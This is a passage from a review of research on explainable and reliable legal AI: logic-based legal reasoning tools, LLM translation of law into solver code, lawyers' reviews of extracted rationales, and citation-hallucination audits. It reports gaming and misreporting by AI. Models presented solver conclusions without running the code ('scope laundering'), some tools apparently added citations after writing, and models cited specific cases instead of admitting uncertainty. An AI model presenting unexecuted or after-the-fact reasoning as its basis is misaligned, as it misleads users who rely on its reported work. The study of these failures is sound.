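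Criminal law is harder to encode because many of its terms are vague. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) translates parts of the Italian Criminal Code into logical rules. In one small example, the tool concludes that Carlo injured Beatrice and lists the reasons underneath: he caused her a skin lesion and intended to harm her. The explanation is easy to follow, but a person typed in both facts. In a real trial, the parties might dispute whether Carlo intended any harm, and the tool does not help with the evidence on that question.

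When a term is vague, XAI-LAW can calculate several outcomes. Italian law distinguishes snatch theft, where the thief uses force only on the object, from robbery, where the violence extends to the victim. Which crime applies can depend on how closely the object was attached to the victim's body. There is no objective scale for this, so the tool produces a separate scenario for each degree of closeness. New evidence, such as a photograph showing a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist, can eliminate some of these scenarios.

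The tool also flags contradictions between legal authorities. A court in Bari ruled in 2022 that neck pain is only pain, whereas Italy's highest court had treated it as an illness in 2008. The difference matters because causing an illness can count as personal injury. One principle of Italian law favours the later ruling and another favours the higher court, and XAI-LAW reports the conflict for the user to resolve. It can also learn rules from past judgments, and it marks results that depend on these rules because earlier judgments can guide Italian courts but don't bind them.

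A full list of rules may be more than a user wants. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) presents explanations developed for a Dutch tax authority system that calculates interest on tax assessments. Users choose from a set of questions and get answers as text, tables or diagrams.

The experts who write the rules can ask whether the system can produce every output and, if not, see which values it cannot derive, such as the start date of an interest period. Support staff who deal with the public can ask why a taxpayer has to pay interest. They get the rule, a link to the law and the conditions that were met, such as an overdue payment. Other questions cover why the system did not reach a different decision and what would have to change to get one. All the answers draw on the same rules, so the authority can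 adapt an explanation to its reader without inventing a separate rationale.

### Language models as translators of law into logic

Encoding laws by hand takes expert time. Dovier and colleagues asked ChatGPT to encode the idea of an object held tightly against the victim's body, and it defined this as the thief having gained control of the object. The code looked reasonable but encoded a different legal idea.

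A more cautious approach has the model translate only the facts. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on US tax cases. The model translated each case description into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a Prolog program applied tax rules that people had already encoded. GPT-4o found the exact tax in 10% of cases when it answered directly and in 82% when it only translated the facts. The newer GPT-5.1 did almost equally well both ways, with 82% when it answered directly and 83% when it translated.

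The researchers then changed figures in the rules and cases so that models could not rely on answers they might have seen in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to yes-or-no questions that require a calculation.

| Model | Direct answer, original cases | Direct answer, changed rules and cases | Translation to Prolog, original cases | Translation to Prolog, changed rules and cases |
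|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 73 | 95 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 75 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 82 | 96 | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 84 | 94 | 84 |

Translation was usually much steadier, except with GPT-4.1. Memorised answers are one likely reason the direct answers got worse, but the new questions may also have been harder, since their false tax amounts were only 1% to 5% away from the true ones. The comparison also favours Prolog because the researchers calculated the correct answers with the same encoded rules that the Prolog system used, so a mistake in those rules would not have counted against it.

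On questions that needed no arithmetic, such as whether someone is a dependent, direct answers were right 83% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 76% to 81% for translation. Logic helps more when the hard part is applying many precise rules than when it is understanding the description.

Translation also helps users who cannot easily recognise a wrong answer, because the system can decline to answer when the generated program fails a check. Kordjamshidi and colleagues reprint earlier results by Jurayj and colleagues in which GPT-5, answering directly, got 76% of tax amounts right and 24% wrong. When it translated cases for use with human-written rules, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and gave no answer for the rest, which a person would have to work out.

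Contracts are a harder test because the model has to translate the legal text as well. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and asked whether a statement followed from each clause. Under their strict definition, a clause P entails a statement H if P cannot be true while H is false (P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable). P contradicts H if both cannot be true together. Otherwise, the answer is "neutral".

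The models first answered from the text alone. They then translated the clause and the statement into logic, and each model answered again from its own translation. The researchers compared these second answers with the results from Z3, a solver that checks whether formulas can be true together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of examples whose solver code was still unusable after three repair attempts.

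| Model | Answer from the text | Model's answer from its translation | Solver's answer | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%. Translation helped Claude a great deal and two other models slightly. Every model scored higher than the solver that ran its code, partly because some of the programs were broken.

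The models scored better, but they often gave an answer without executing the code, although the prompt told them to run the solver. Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for cases where a model labels a clause as entailing or contradicting the statement, but the code returns "neutral" when run. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the invalid inputs. A lawyer would see formulas followed by a conclusion and assume that the formulas produced it. Some of these conclusions were correct, but the formal explanation was unfaithful.

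Developers can avoid this problem by running the solver separately and displaying its actual result, as in the tax experiments. Mistakes in the translation are harder to prevent. When a model translated a clause requiring each party to return materials on request, it added rules, absent from the clause, about permissions and about obligations that survive the contract. A solver treats such additions like the real terms, so it can produce a valid proof of something the contract does not support.

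Lawyers also make assumptions that are not in the text, often with good reason. When Wang and colleagues relabelled existing examples under the strict definition, 71 statements changed from "entailed" to "neutral". One clause, for instance, allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. If the agreement states that purpose, the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, but the clause alone does not establish that the agreement states it.

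*Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (Wang and Gilpin, 2026) proposes making these assumptions visible. When the solver returns "neutral", the system would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the matter and ask a lawyer whether the law or the context supplies them. In the example above, the lawyer would need to check only whether the agreement defines the purpose. This is still a proposal, but it would direct someone looking for errors to the weakest point in the argument.

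Other researchers are translating whole statutes. In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on criminal cases, one language model acts as prosecutor and another as defence counsel. Each extracts the facts independently, and software converts them into formulas. A solver then determines the charge and, in a drug case, the sentencing range for the quantity involved. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a similar system called LexGuard, whose solver also checks for inconsistencies between the extracted facts and the candidate statutes. Comparing two opposing accounts may expose a disputed fact that a single reading would miss. It is less likely to catch an error in the encoded statute, because both sides argue from the same rules. Even if a solver proves that these rules are consistent, they may still misstate the law.

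### How far faithfulness by construction goes

Supporters of rule-based systems often argue that these systems' explanations are faithful by construction, because they list the rules that produced the answer. This argument applies only to the steps that the rules carry out.

| System | Who or what turns the case into facts | Who or what supplies the rules | What derives the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
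| SCALE, as tested | 46 trained models | Patterns learned from past cases | A learned model |
| Liverpool hybrid | A language model | Researchers and legal experts | Fixed logic |
| Police data engine | An official | Researchers | A rule engine |
| XAI-LAW | A person | Researchers, with some rules learned from judgments | A logic solver |
| Tax experiments | A language model | People | A Prolog program |
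| Contract experiments | A language model | A language model | A solver, or the model itself |

The claim holds for the last step wherever fixed logic or a solver derives the outcome and the user sees its real output. If the trace shows that a complaint failed because the domain name was not confusingly similar to the trademark, that is why the program rejected it, and few other kinds of explanation offer this much certainty. Changing that fact and rerunning the program will show whether the outcome changes.

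The trace does not show how the system arrived at the facts. For example, the first stage of a system that predicts the outcomes of domain-name disputes might learn that complaints from a certain large law firm usually succeed. It might then mark "the holder diverts the complainant's visitors for profit" as present whenever that firm's name appears. The second stage would apply the rule on bad faith correctly, and the trace would faithfully report that step. The user would see a sound legal argument that omits the real reason for the prediction, which is the law firm's name.

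The user can still catch some of these errors by comparing each factual feature with the file. This is easy for a feature like the trademark's presence in the domain name, but deciding whether the holder meant to profit from confusion takes evidence and judgment. If a system stops at broad features like intent, the language model still decides the hardest part of the case internally. Breaking these features down into smaller facts, such as what the website sold and when the holder registered the name, lets the user verify more, but the model then has more facts to identify correctly.

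## Lawyers' reviews of the passages models rely on

Many systems that predict court rulings consist of a single trained model, with no list of rules to trace. Researchers often explain such a model's prediction with a rationale, meaning the passages of the case that the prediction depends on. A lawyer can read these passages and judge whether they are good reasons for the outcome. In the studies so far, lawyers have mostly found them poor reasons, even when the passages scored well on tests of faithfulness.

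### How researchers score a rationale

A faithful rationale should pass two tests. The model should stay about as confident in its prediction when it reads only the rationale (sufficiency), and it should become much less confident when the rationale is removed from the text (comprehensiveness). *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationales, defined a measure for each but noted that the best way to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

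Later versions of these scores also account for the model's confidence when it is given blank text. In the formulas below, *R* is the rationale and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gave for the full text.

```
Suff(R)     = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(R alone))
NormSuff(R) = (Suff(R) − Suff(blank)) / (1 − Suff(blank))

Comp(R)     = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without R))
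NormComp(R) = Comp(R) / (1 − Suff(blank))
```

Suppose a model predicts that a state denied someone a fair trial. Its confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.7 on the rationale alone, 0.6 with the rationale removed and 0.5 on blank text.

- **Sufficiency** is 1 − (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.8 for the rationale and 1 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6 for blank text. The normalised score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.
- **Comprehensiveness** is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The normalised score is 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

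Giving the model the full case instead of blank text raises its confidence by 0.4. The rationale alone produces half of that rise, and removing the rationale from the case takes away three quarters of it. These two scores, for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can differ a good deal. If a file mentions the same beating in two places, a rationale containing only one of them may be sufficient without being comprehensive, because the other mention remains when the rationale is removed.

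Both scores measure only how the model's confidence responds. A string of dates would score well if the model reacted to dates. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) left human reviewers out of its faithfulness tests, arguing that people can judge only plausibility. Faithfulness scores can also contradict each other. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research on a measure that counts how many important words someone must remove before the prediction changes. The explanations that did best on this measure sometimes had the worst sufficiency.

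### A corrected set of human rights cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared faithfulness scores with a lawyer's opinion of the same passages. They trained a model to predict from the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases whether the Court had found a violation.

They first had to build a new dataset, because earlier ones contained many false "no violation" labels. The Court rejects around 90% of applications as inadmissible, without deciding whether the state violated the applicant's rights. Earlier datasets counted many of these cases as non-violations. They also missed violations when the Court's conclusion didn't contain expected keywords such as "violation". In the training part of a 2019 dataset, only 652 of the 3,549 "no violation" labels were correct. A 2021 dataset was much more accurate, with 726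 of 762 correct. A model trained on the 2019 labels might learn to recognise inadmissible applications, and its rationales would then have little to do with human rights violations.

The researchers downloaded about 390,000 entries from the Court's public database and kept the 89,000 usable documents in English. A legal expert helped them design filters to separate violations from non-violations. They excluded cases in which the Court found the same article both violated and not violated. This left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without one, so they trained and tested on all 1,573 non-violation cases and an equal number of violation cases.

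The classifier was LEGAL-BERT, a small language model trained on legal text. It reached an F1 of 0.77, where random guessing would give about 0.5. It did better on Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life (0.83), than on Article 6, the right to a fair trial (0.76). A classifier with these scores still makes many wrong predictions, and the extraction methods produce a rationale for those too.

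### Two ways to extract a rationale

The researchers tested two extraction methods on this classifier. One, MaRC (Masked Rationale Creation), learns which parts of a text to blank out. It adjusts this mask until the rationale, the text left visible, is as short as possible and enough to preserve the prediction, while the removed words alone are not enough. The original version of MaRC selected evidence for the correct answer. Namazov and colleagues had it select evidence for the model's own prediction, since the correct answer is unavailable when a tool is in real use.

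ISR, the method from the 2021 paper on flexible rationales, combines seven techniques for scoring each word's importance. One uses attention weights, another (LIME) approximates the model with a simpler one, and a third assigns scores at random. ISR forms candidate rationales of different lengths from the high-scoring words and, for each case, chooses the candidate whose removal changes the prediction most. The original version extracted one rationale per text, which could be a single word. For court cases, the researchers modified it to extract several passages of at least five tokens (words or parts of words) each.

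The table compares both methods with random selection and with two of the techniques that ISR draws on.

| Measure | Random | Attention weights | LIME | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Classifier's F1 on the rationale alone (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
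| Classifier's F1 with the rationale removed (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

MaRC is clearly ahead on the two normalised scores, partly because it is designed to search for passages that are sufficient and comprehensive. ISR chooses passages based on the effect of removing them, which probably explains why it does fairly well on comprehensiveness but hardly better than random selection on sufficiency.

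MaRC looks less faithful in the other two rows, which report F1. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.58 when it read only MaRC's passages, but only to 0.73 when it read the passages chosen by attention weights. F1 depends on whether the answers are right, whereas the normalised scores track the model's confidence. The researchers also deleted the words that each method ranked as most important, retrained the classifier and measured how much worse it became. Attention weights did best on this test, and ISR did better than MaRC. The scores of 0.61 and 0.78 may therefore overstate how faithful MaRC's rationales are.

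### What the legal experts found

Two legal experts took part in the main review, which covered ten cases that neither of them knew. Five concerned Article 6 and five Article 8, and in all ten the Court had found a violation. Expert A read the facts, knowing which article the state had violated, and selected the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then read three sets of passages for each case, one each from MaRC, ISR and Expert A, without the rest of the text. For each set, Expert B answered two questions:

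- Do the passages, taken together, support the finding of a violation?
- Do they contain more or less all the information needed to conclude that a violation occurred?

There was little earlier guidance on how to judge legal rationales, so four legal experts developed the instructions by working through twelve pilot decisions and discussing their disagreements.

MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed both in nine. Expert B often could not make sense of them. Some fragments had no verb ("non-enforcement (section 74)") or no subject ("stated that, based"). Others were parts of dates or strings of numbers ("000.8. on 28"). Sometimes a passage broke off just before or after the words that stated the legal point.

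The worst example is *Malayevy v. Russia*, which involved a flat in Moscow and an eviction. ISR extracted 25 fragments from it, including "gift . b . annulment", "sold the" and "enforcement proceedings . 18 . on 30". A reader can guess the subject but not who did what to whom. Expert B called them "random words" that made no sense.

Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long, unbroken parts of them, which kept the events in order. This matters especially for fair-trial complaints, which can depend on the sequence of hearings and appeals. The human selections contained less text than MaRC's (3,959 tokens in 91 passages, compared with 5,183 tokens in 168), but Expert B found them far more sufficient, so selecting too little text was not MaRC's problem.

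In an earlier round with five other cases, annotators judged each passage separately. They found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The researchers dropped this test from the main study because single passages gave so little information, and a set of passages can be informative even when each one alone is not. Still, these low counts make it less likely that Expert B was just unusually strict.

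### Language models as reviewers

The expert review cost thousands of euros, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They gave the same 30 sets of passages and the same two questions to three open models: Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 (27 billion). They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

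Llama had the best score, 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), when judging whether the passages were sufficient. Gemma scored −0.23, worse than chance, when judging whether the passages supported the outcome. Giving the models Expert B's verdicts on four other cases as examples raised scores in some settings and lowered them in others.

In one of these settings, Mixtral and Gemma agreed strongly with each other about sufficiency (kappa 0.87) but only weakly with Expert B (0.19 and 0.21). A developer who treated agreement between models as a sign of accuracy would have reached the wrong conclusion. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the results don't show how well a current model would do.

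### Earlier studies of passages and experts

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether a model selected the same passages as a lawyer. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, trained a model to predict which articles an applicant to the European Court had accused a state of violating. The model first selected about 30% of the paragraphs describing the facts and then made its prediction from those alone. This design makes the rationale more faithful, although information from the other paragraphs could still affect the prediction, because the model processed the whole text before selecting.

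A lawyer with experience of the Court marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. For each case, the researchers took as many of the model's top-ranked paragraphs as the lawyer had marked and checked how many were the same. On average, 53.6% were, compared with 35.1% for a random selection. The model also selected paragraphs for poor reasons, treating mentions of medical examinations as signs of torture and mentions of appeals to higher courts as signs of unlawful detention, even without concrete evidence of either.

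*Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) checked two methods of scoring paragraphs against the paragraphs the European Court referred to in its reasons. The scores had almost no relationship to the Court's references, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.094 in size, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a custody case, the model correctly predicted that the state had not violated the right to a fair trial. One method's top-ranked paragraph, about a father's failure to submit required documents, helps explain that prediction, but its second-ranked paragraph pointed towards a violation.

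The same researchers also removed information about legal concepts from the model's internal representation of each case. The model's predictions did not become significantly worse, so the researchers concluded that it was not relying on legal reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the largest drop, 0.26 in F1, would matter in practice even though it was not statistically significant, and they could not detect many of the concepts in the model even before removing them.

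For *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024), two law students and a lawyer annotated 108 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court in German, French and Italian. Unlike earlier annotators, they marked passages that opposed the judgment as well as passages that supported it. The researchers then deleted one to four sentences at a time and recorded whether the model's confidence rose or fell. If it fell, they concluded that the model had used the deleted passage as support.

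The models seldom matched the experts. On a scale from 0 to 100, F1 for supporting passages ranged from 11 to 20 in Italian and from 40 to 49 in French. For opposing passages, it stayed below 4. The scoring was harsh because it used only the direction of the change in confidence, so even a tiny increase was enough to classify a neutral sentence as opposing the judgment.

Better predictions did not always come with better explanations. Adding machine-translated cases to one model's training data raised its prediction score in German from 68.7 to 70.6 but lowered its score for supporting passages from 27.0 to 22.0.

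### How far experts agree with each other

Lawyers disagree about which passages matter, so a mismatch with one lawyer's selection doesn't prove that a model is wrong. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two human rights experts read the facts of 40 European Court cases, predicted the outcome on each article and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. The average kappa between their highlights was only 0.24. It was above 0.4, the usual threshold for moderate agreement, for just 13 of the 76 combinations of case and article.

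The experts said they needed more detail about the complaint. Article 6, for instance, has several parts, and a fact relevant to one may be irrelevant to another. The experts also highlighted different amounts of text, with one averaging 485 words and the other 373. The Swiss annotators, who read the entire decision, including the court's reasoning, agreed much more closely. The experts therefore probably disagreed partly because they had to select reasons without knowing which ones had persuaded the court.

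Namazov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking whether the passages supported the outcome rather than whether they matched someone else's choice. Two lawyers might select different paragraphs and still accept each other's as good reasons. Chalkidis and colleagues' expert similarly said that some of the relevant paragraphs can be enough to justify a complaint.

### Ratings of written explanations

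Language models can also generate new text to explain a prediction, which avoids broken sentences. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to predict decisions of the Supreme Court of India and explain them. Three legal experts rated 25 explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity and for linking, meaning how well the explanation led to the predicted outcome.

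| What the model received | Clarity | Linking | F1 of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 3.13 | 3.66 | 0.70 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 3.20 | 3.80 | 0.70 |
| The above, plus lower-court rulings | 3.33 | 3.87 | 0.72 |
| The above, plus the parties' arguments | 3.47 | 4.00 | 0.74 |
| All of the above, with an instruction to think step by step | 3.73 | 4.27 | 0.74 |

The experts agreed well with each other, and the explanations became clearer as the model received more material. But both ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. A well-argued explanation of a wrong prediction could score 5 for linking because it would still support that prediction.

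Written explanations are easier to read than extracted passages, but these ratings don't show that they are better overall. An extracted passage is certain to be in the file, and researchers can remove it to see whether the prediction changes. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores don't work this way for free text, because the explanation isn't part of the input. Researchers need other tests for written explanations, such as replacing the legal authority cited in the explanation and checking whether the answer changes.

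### Poor reasons or badly cut passages

Two main explanations could account for the gap Namazov and colleagues found between MaRC's faithfulness scores and Expert B's verdicts. The classifier may have relied on facts that are poor legal reasons, or it may have relied on good ones that the extraction method cut into pieces too small to understand.

*Vassallo v. Hungary* shows how the cutting can happen. In that case, a father wanted his children returned to Spain. Expert A selected a passage explaining that he had gone home to Ibiza alone after a family holiday, while the mother took the children to Hungary and told him that she meant to stay. MaRC selected only "ibiza alone . b . went to hungary" from the same place. These words describe a key event but omit that the mother took the children, which is what made it important. The software had also converted the text to lower case and put spaces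 around the punctuation, so the model's passages looked worse than Expert A's regardless of their content.

Poorly cut passages cannot be the whole explanation. Chalkidis and colleagues' model selected complete paragraphs, and these still often differed from the ones the lawyer chose. In the Swiss study, replacing the name of the lower court flipped some predictions, and in one model it changed almost 5% of them from approval to dismissal. The name is about seven words in a text of about 350, and it is not a legal reason to allow or dismiss an appeal. These were small models like the new classifier, which may well have had similar weaknesses.

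In *Malayevy*, ISR seems to have picked up punctuation and layout, since all 25 of its fragments contain a full stop and 14 contain the number of a new paragraph. Across the test cases, its passages were hardly more sufficient than random ones, so the classifier probably didn't rely on them. ISR's poor reviews are therefore weak evidence of what the classifier did rely on.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations for MaRC by extending each fragment to the full sentence or paragraph, restoring the original formatting and asking the expert again. If the longer passages were convincing, developers could fix much of the problem by changing what the tool displays. If the passages were still poor reasons, a better display would not help, and users would have grounds to distrust the prediction itself, even when it was correct.

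### What ten cases can show

The review is strong evidence that passages can score well on the usual faithfulness measures and still be useless to a lawyer. This is a limited claim that even a few clear examples would establish, and there were seven. Developers therefore still need to show the passages to lawyers, even when the sufficiency score is high.

Ten cases are too few to measure how often this happens. If they were a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 35% and 93%. The difference between MaRC's seven failures and ISR's nine could easily be chance. One expert gave all the main verdicts, and they covered only one small classifier and one court, so the rate could be quite different for a current language model or an ordinary civil claim.

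The review also did not test whether the passages help users catch wrong predictions. The Court had found a violation in all ten cases, and Expert B had to say whether the passages supported that outcome. A lawyer using a real system would not know the outcome and would have to decide whether to trust the prediction. Weak passages might even be useful if they made the lawyer suspicious of a wrong prediction. To find out, researchers would have to give lawyers both right and wrong predictions and see whether the passages helped them tell the two apart.

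## Audits of the citations AI tools give

Users can check whether the precedents and statutes an AI tool cites support its answer, but many don't. Courts have penalised people for filing documents with cases that an AI tool invented or misdescribed. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how often these citations are wrong and to test whether software can catch the errors.

### Four checks on a citation

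A user has to check that a cited authority exists, that it says what the tool claims, that it is still good law, and that it applies to the facts of the case. In an invented example, a landlord has kept a shop tenant's deposit for six weeks since the lease ended. The tool answers that the landlord owes twice the deposit, because a landlord who keeps one for more than 30 days must pay double. It cites page 212 of *Adler v. Boone Properties* (2015).

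| Check | What the user looks up | How the citation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | The case name, volume and page in a legal database | There is no such case, or the reference belongs to a case with a different name |
| It says what the tool claims | Page 212 of the decision | The page describes the tenant's argument, which the court went on to reject |
| It is still good law | Later decisions and statutes | In 2021 the legislature replaced the double payment with interest |
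| It applies to these facts | The facts of *Adler* and of this lease | The rule covers only homes, and this tenant rented a shop |

Checking that a cited case exists takes seconds with a good database, but checking that it supports the claim takes legal judgment. A citation that fails only the second check is especially dangerous, because a tenant, for example, can read a real, current case that seems to support the claim and still lose.

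*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool could answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so a user who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open. Taranukhin and Shwartz also want audits to check the status of the source, since a dissenting opinion or an agency's FAQ page may say exactly what the tool claims without being binding.

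Some benchmarks score several of these checks separately. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), for instance, rates citations in Chinese legal research reports on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Many of the largest automated audits check only whether the source exists.

### How retrieval tools attach citations

A language model working from memory can produce a plausible case name with a volume and page number that don't exist. Commercial legal research tools reduce this risk with retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a legal database for passages that resemble the question and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer that links to those passages. The links usually lead to real documents, but *Hallucination-Free?*, the Stanford audit of such tools, gives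 examples of errors at several points in this process.

A tool's search can find the wrong document. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. The search probably matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname.

The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the money it lent, but the Court held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a promise by the company behind the game Second Life as a court ruling.

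An AI tool can state outdated law even when the case it cites is still good law. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that was still good law and had a positive symbol in the database, but that case described *Casey* as it stood before the overruling. A positive symbol next to a citation therefore doesn't mean that the older cases discussed in it are still good law.

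Search also does a poor job of stopping AI tools from applying a true rule to the wrong facts, because a rule and its exception often use nearly the same words. The general rule may have appeared far more often in the model's training data, and the model may follow it even when the retrieved text contains the exception.

Some tools may add citations only after writing the text. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, then looked for citations and left out any case the database had flagged as bad law. This would hide the source of the claims that most need checking. A citation added this way could pass all four checks and still be unfaithful. An audit cannot detect this because it only compares the finished text with the source.

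### The Stanford audit of 2024

Between March and May 2024, the researchers tested three commercial tools, and GPT-4 working without a database. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the tests so that nobody could choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Another 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

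Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave correct information without a citation, and as accurate if it was correct and backed by the sources it cited. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with them on 85.4% of 48 sampled answers.

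| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. At the time, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

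The last column alone is not a good way to rank the tools. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's rate largely because it left most questions without a complete answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for a mistake. The questions were also not a sample of lawyers' everyday searches, and many targeted known weak points. But the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions, so the difficult categories don't account for all the hallucinations.

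These figures are out of date. The audit appeared in a journal in 2025, but LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the audit doesn't cover Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released that August.

### Evidence on newer products

Much less independent evidence exists about the tools that replaced them. *VLAIR*, a study published in October 2025 by the benchmarking company Vals AI, tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Half of each score depended on accuracy and 40% on whether the answer cited reliable and relevant authorities, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's press release about the results (2025) gives its own accuracy as 80% and the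 lawyers' as 71%.

That is a strong result for the products tested, but the market leaders did not take part. One company, vLex, agreed to join and then withdrew, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Thomson Reuters (2026) has published its own evaluation of CoCounsel Legal, in which attorneys judged the tool's response stronger than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 complex tasks. This suggests that the tool can do valuable work, but attorneys' preference for a whole response does not measure how often its citations are wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds the same problem across the field, where evaluations appear slowly, measure different tasks, and test particular tools at a single point in time.

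Researchers can test retrieval systems more thoroughly when they build the systems themselves. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested combinations of two search methods and four language models. The 317 test questions covered the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) in English and a national civil code in French. The researchers split each answer into single claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it.

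The system with the fewest errors used keyword search and GPT-5. When it answered questions about the GDPR, 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but its answers averaged about 18 claims, and 20% of them contained at least one hallucinated claim. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being hallucinated, about 24% of 18-claim answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸). Its answers about the civil code were shorter, and 8% contained a hallucinated claim. The worst system, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, hallucinated at least one claim in 48% of its GDPR answers.

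Error rates depended on the search method as well as the model. When Das and colleagues gave GPT-5 passages from a search based on similarity of meaning, the share of GDPR answers with an error rose from 20% to 36%. They also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims, but it is hard to rely on because in several cases it is higher than the rate that also counts the other kind of error, which should be impossible.

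The two audits had different results for questions with a false premise. Das and colleagues found high error rates on these in a follow-up test that used 142 questions written by people, whereas the Stanford researchers found the tools most accurate on them. One reason may be that the Stanford graders accepted a refusal as correct if the tool reported finding no relevant sources.

### Citations from memory

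Many people ask for precedents from a chatbot that isn't connected to a legal database. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without a database on 23,646 tasks built from 1,000 US court opinions. In the two hardest tasks, a model read a legal question from an opinion and had to either name the authorities the court had cited or complete a partial list of them. No model scored above 7 out of 100 on either task. Models scored much higher, mostly between 40 and 96, when they only had to check a citation or case they were given.

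The researchers also calculated a "misleading answer rate", the share of failed answers (those scoring 40 or less) that named a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty. The rate exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models.

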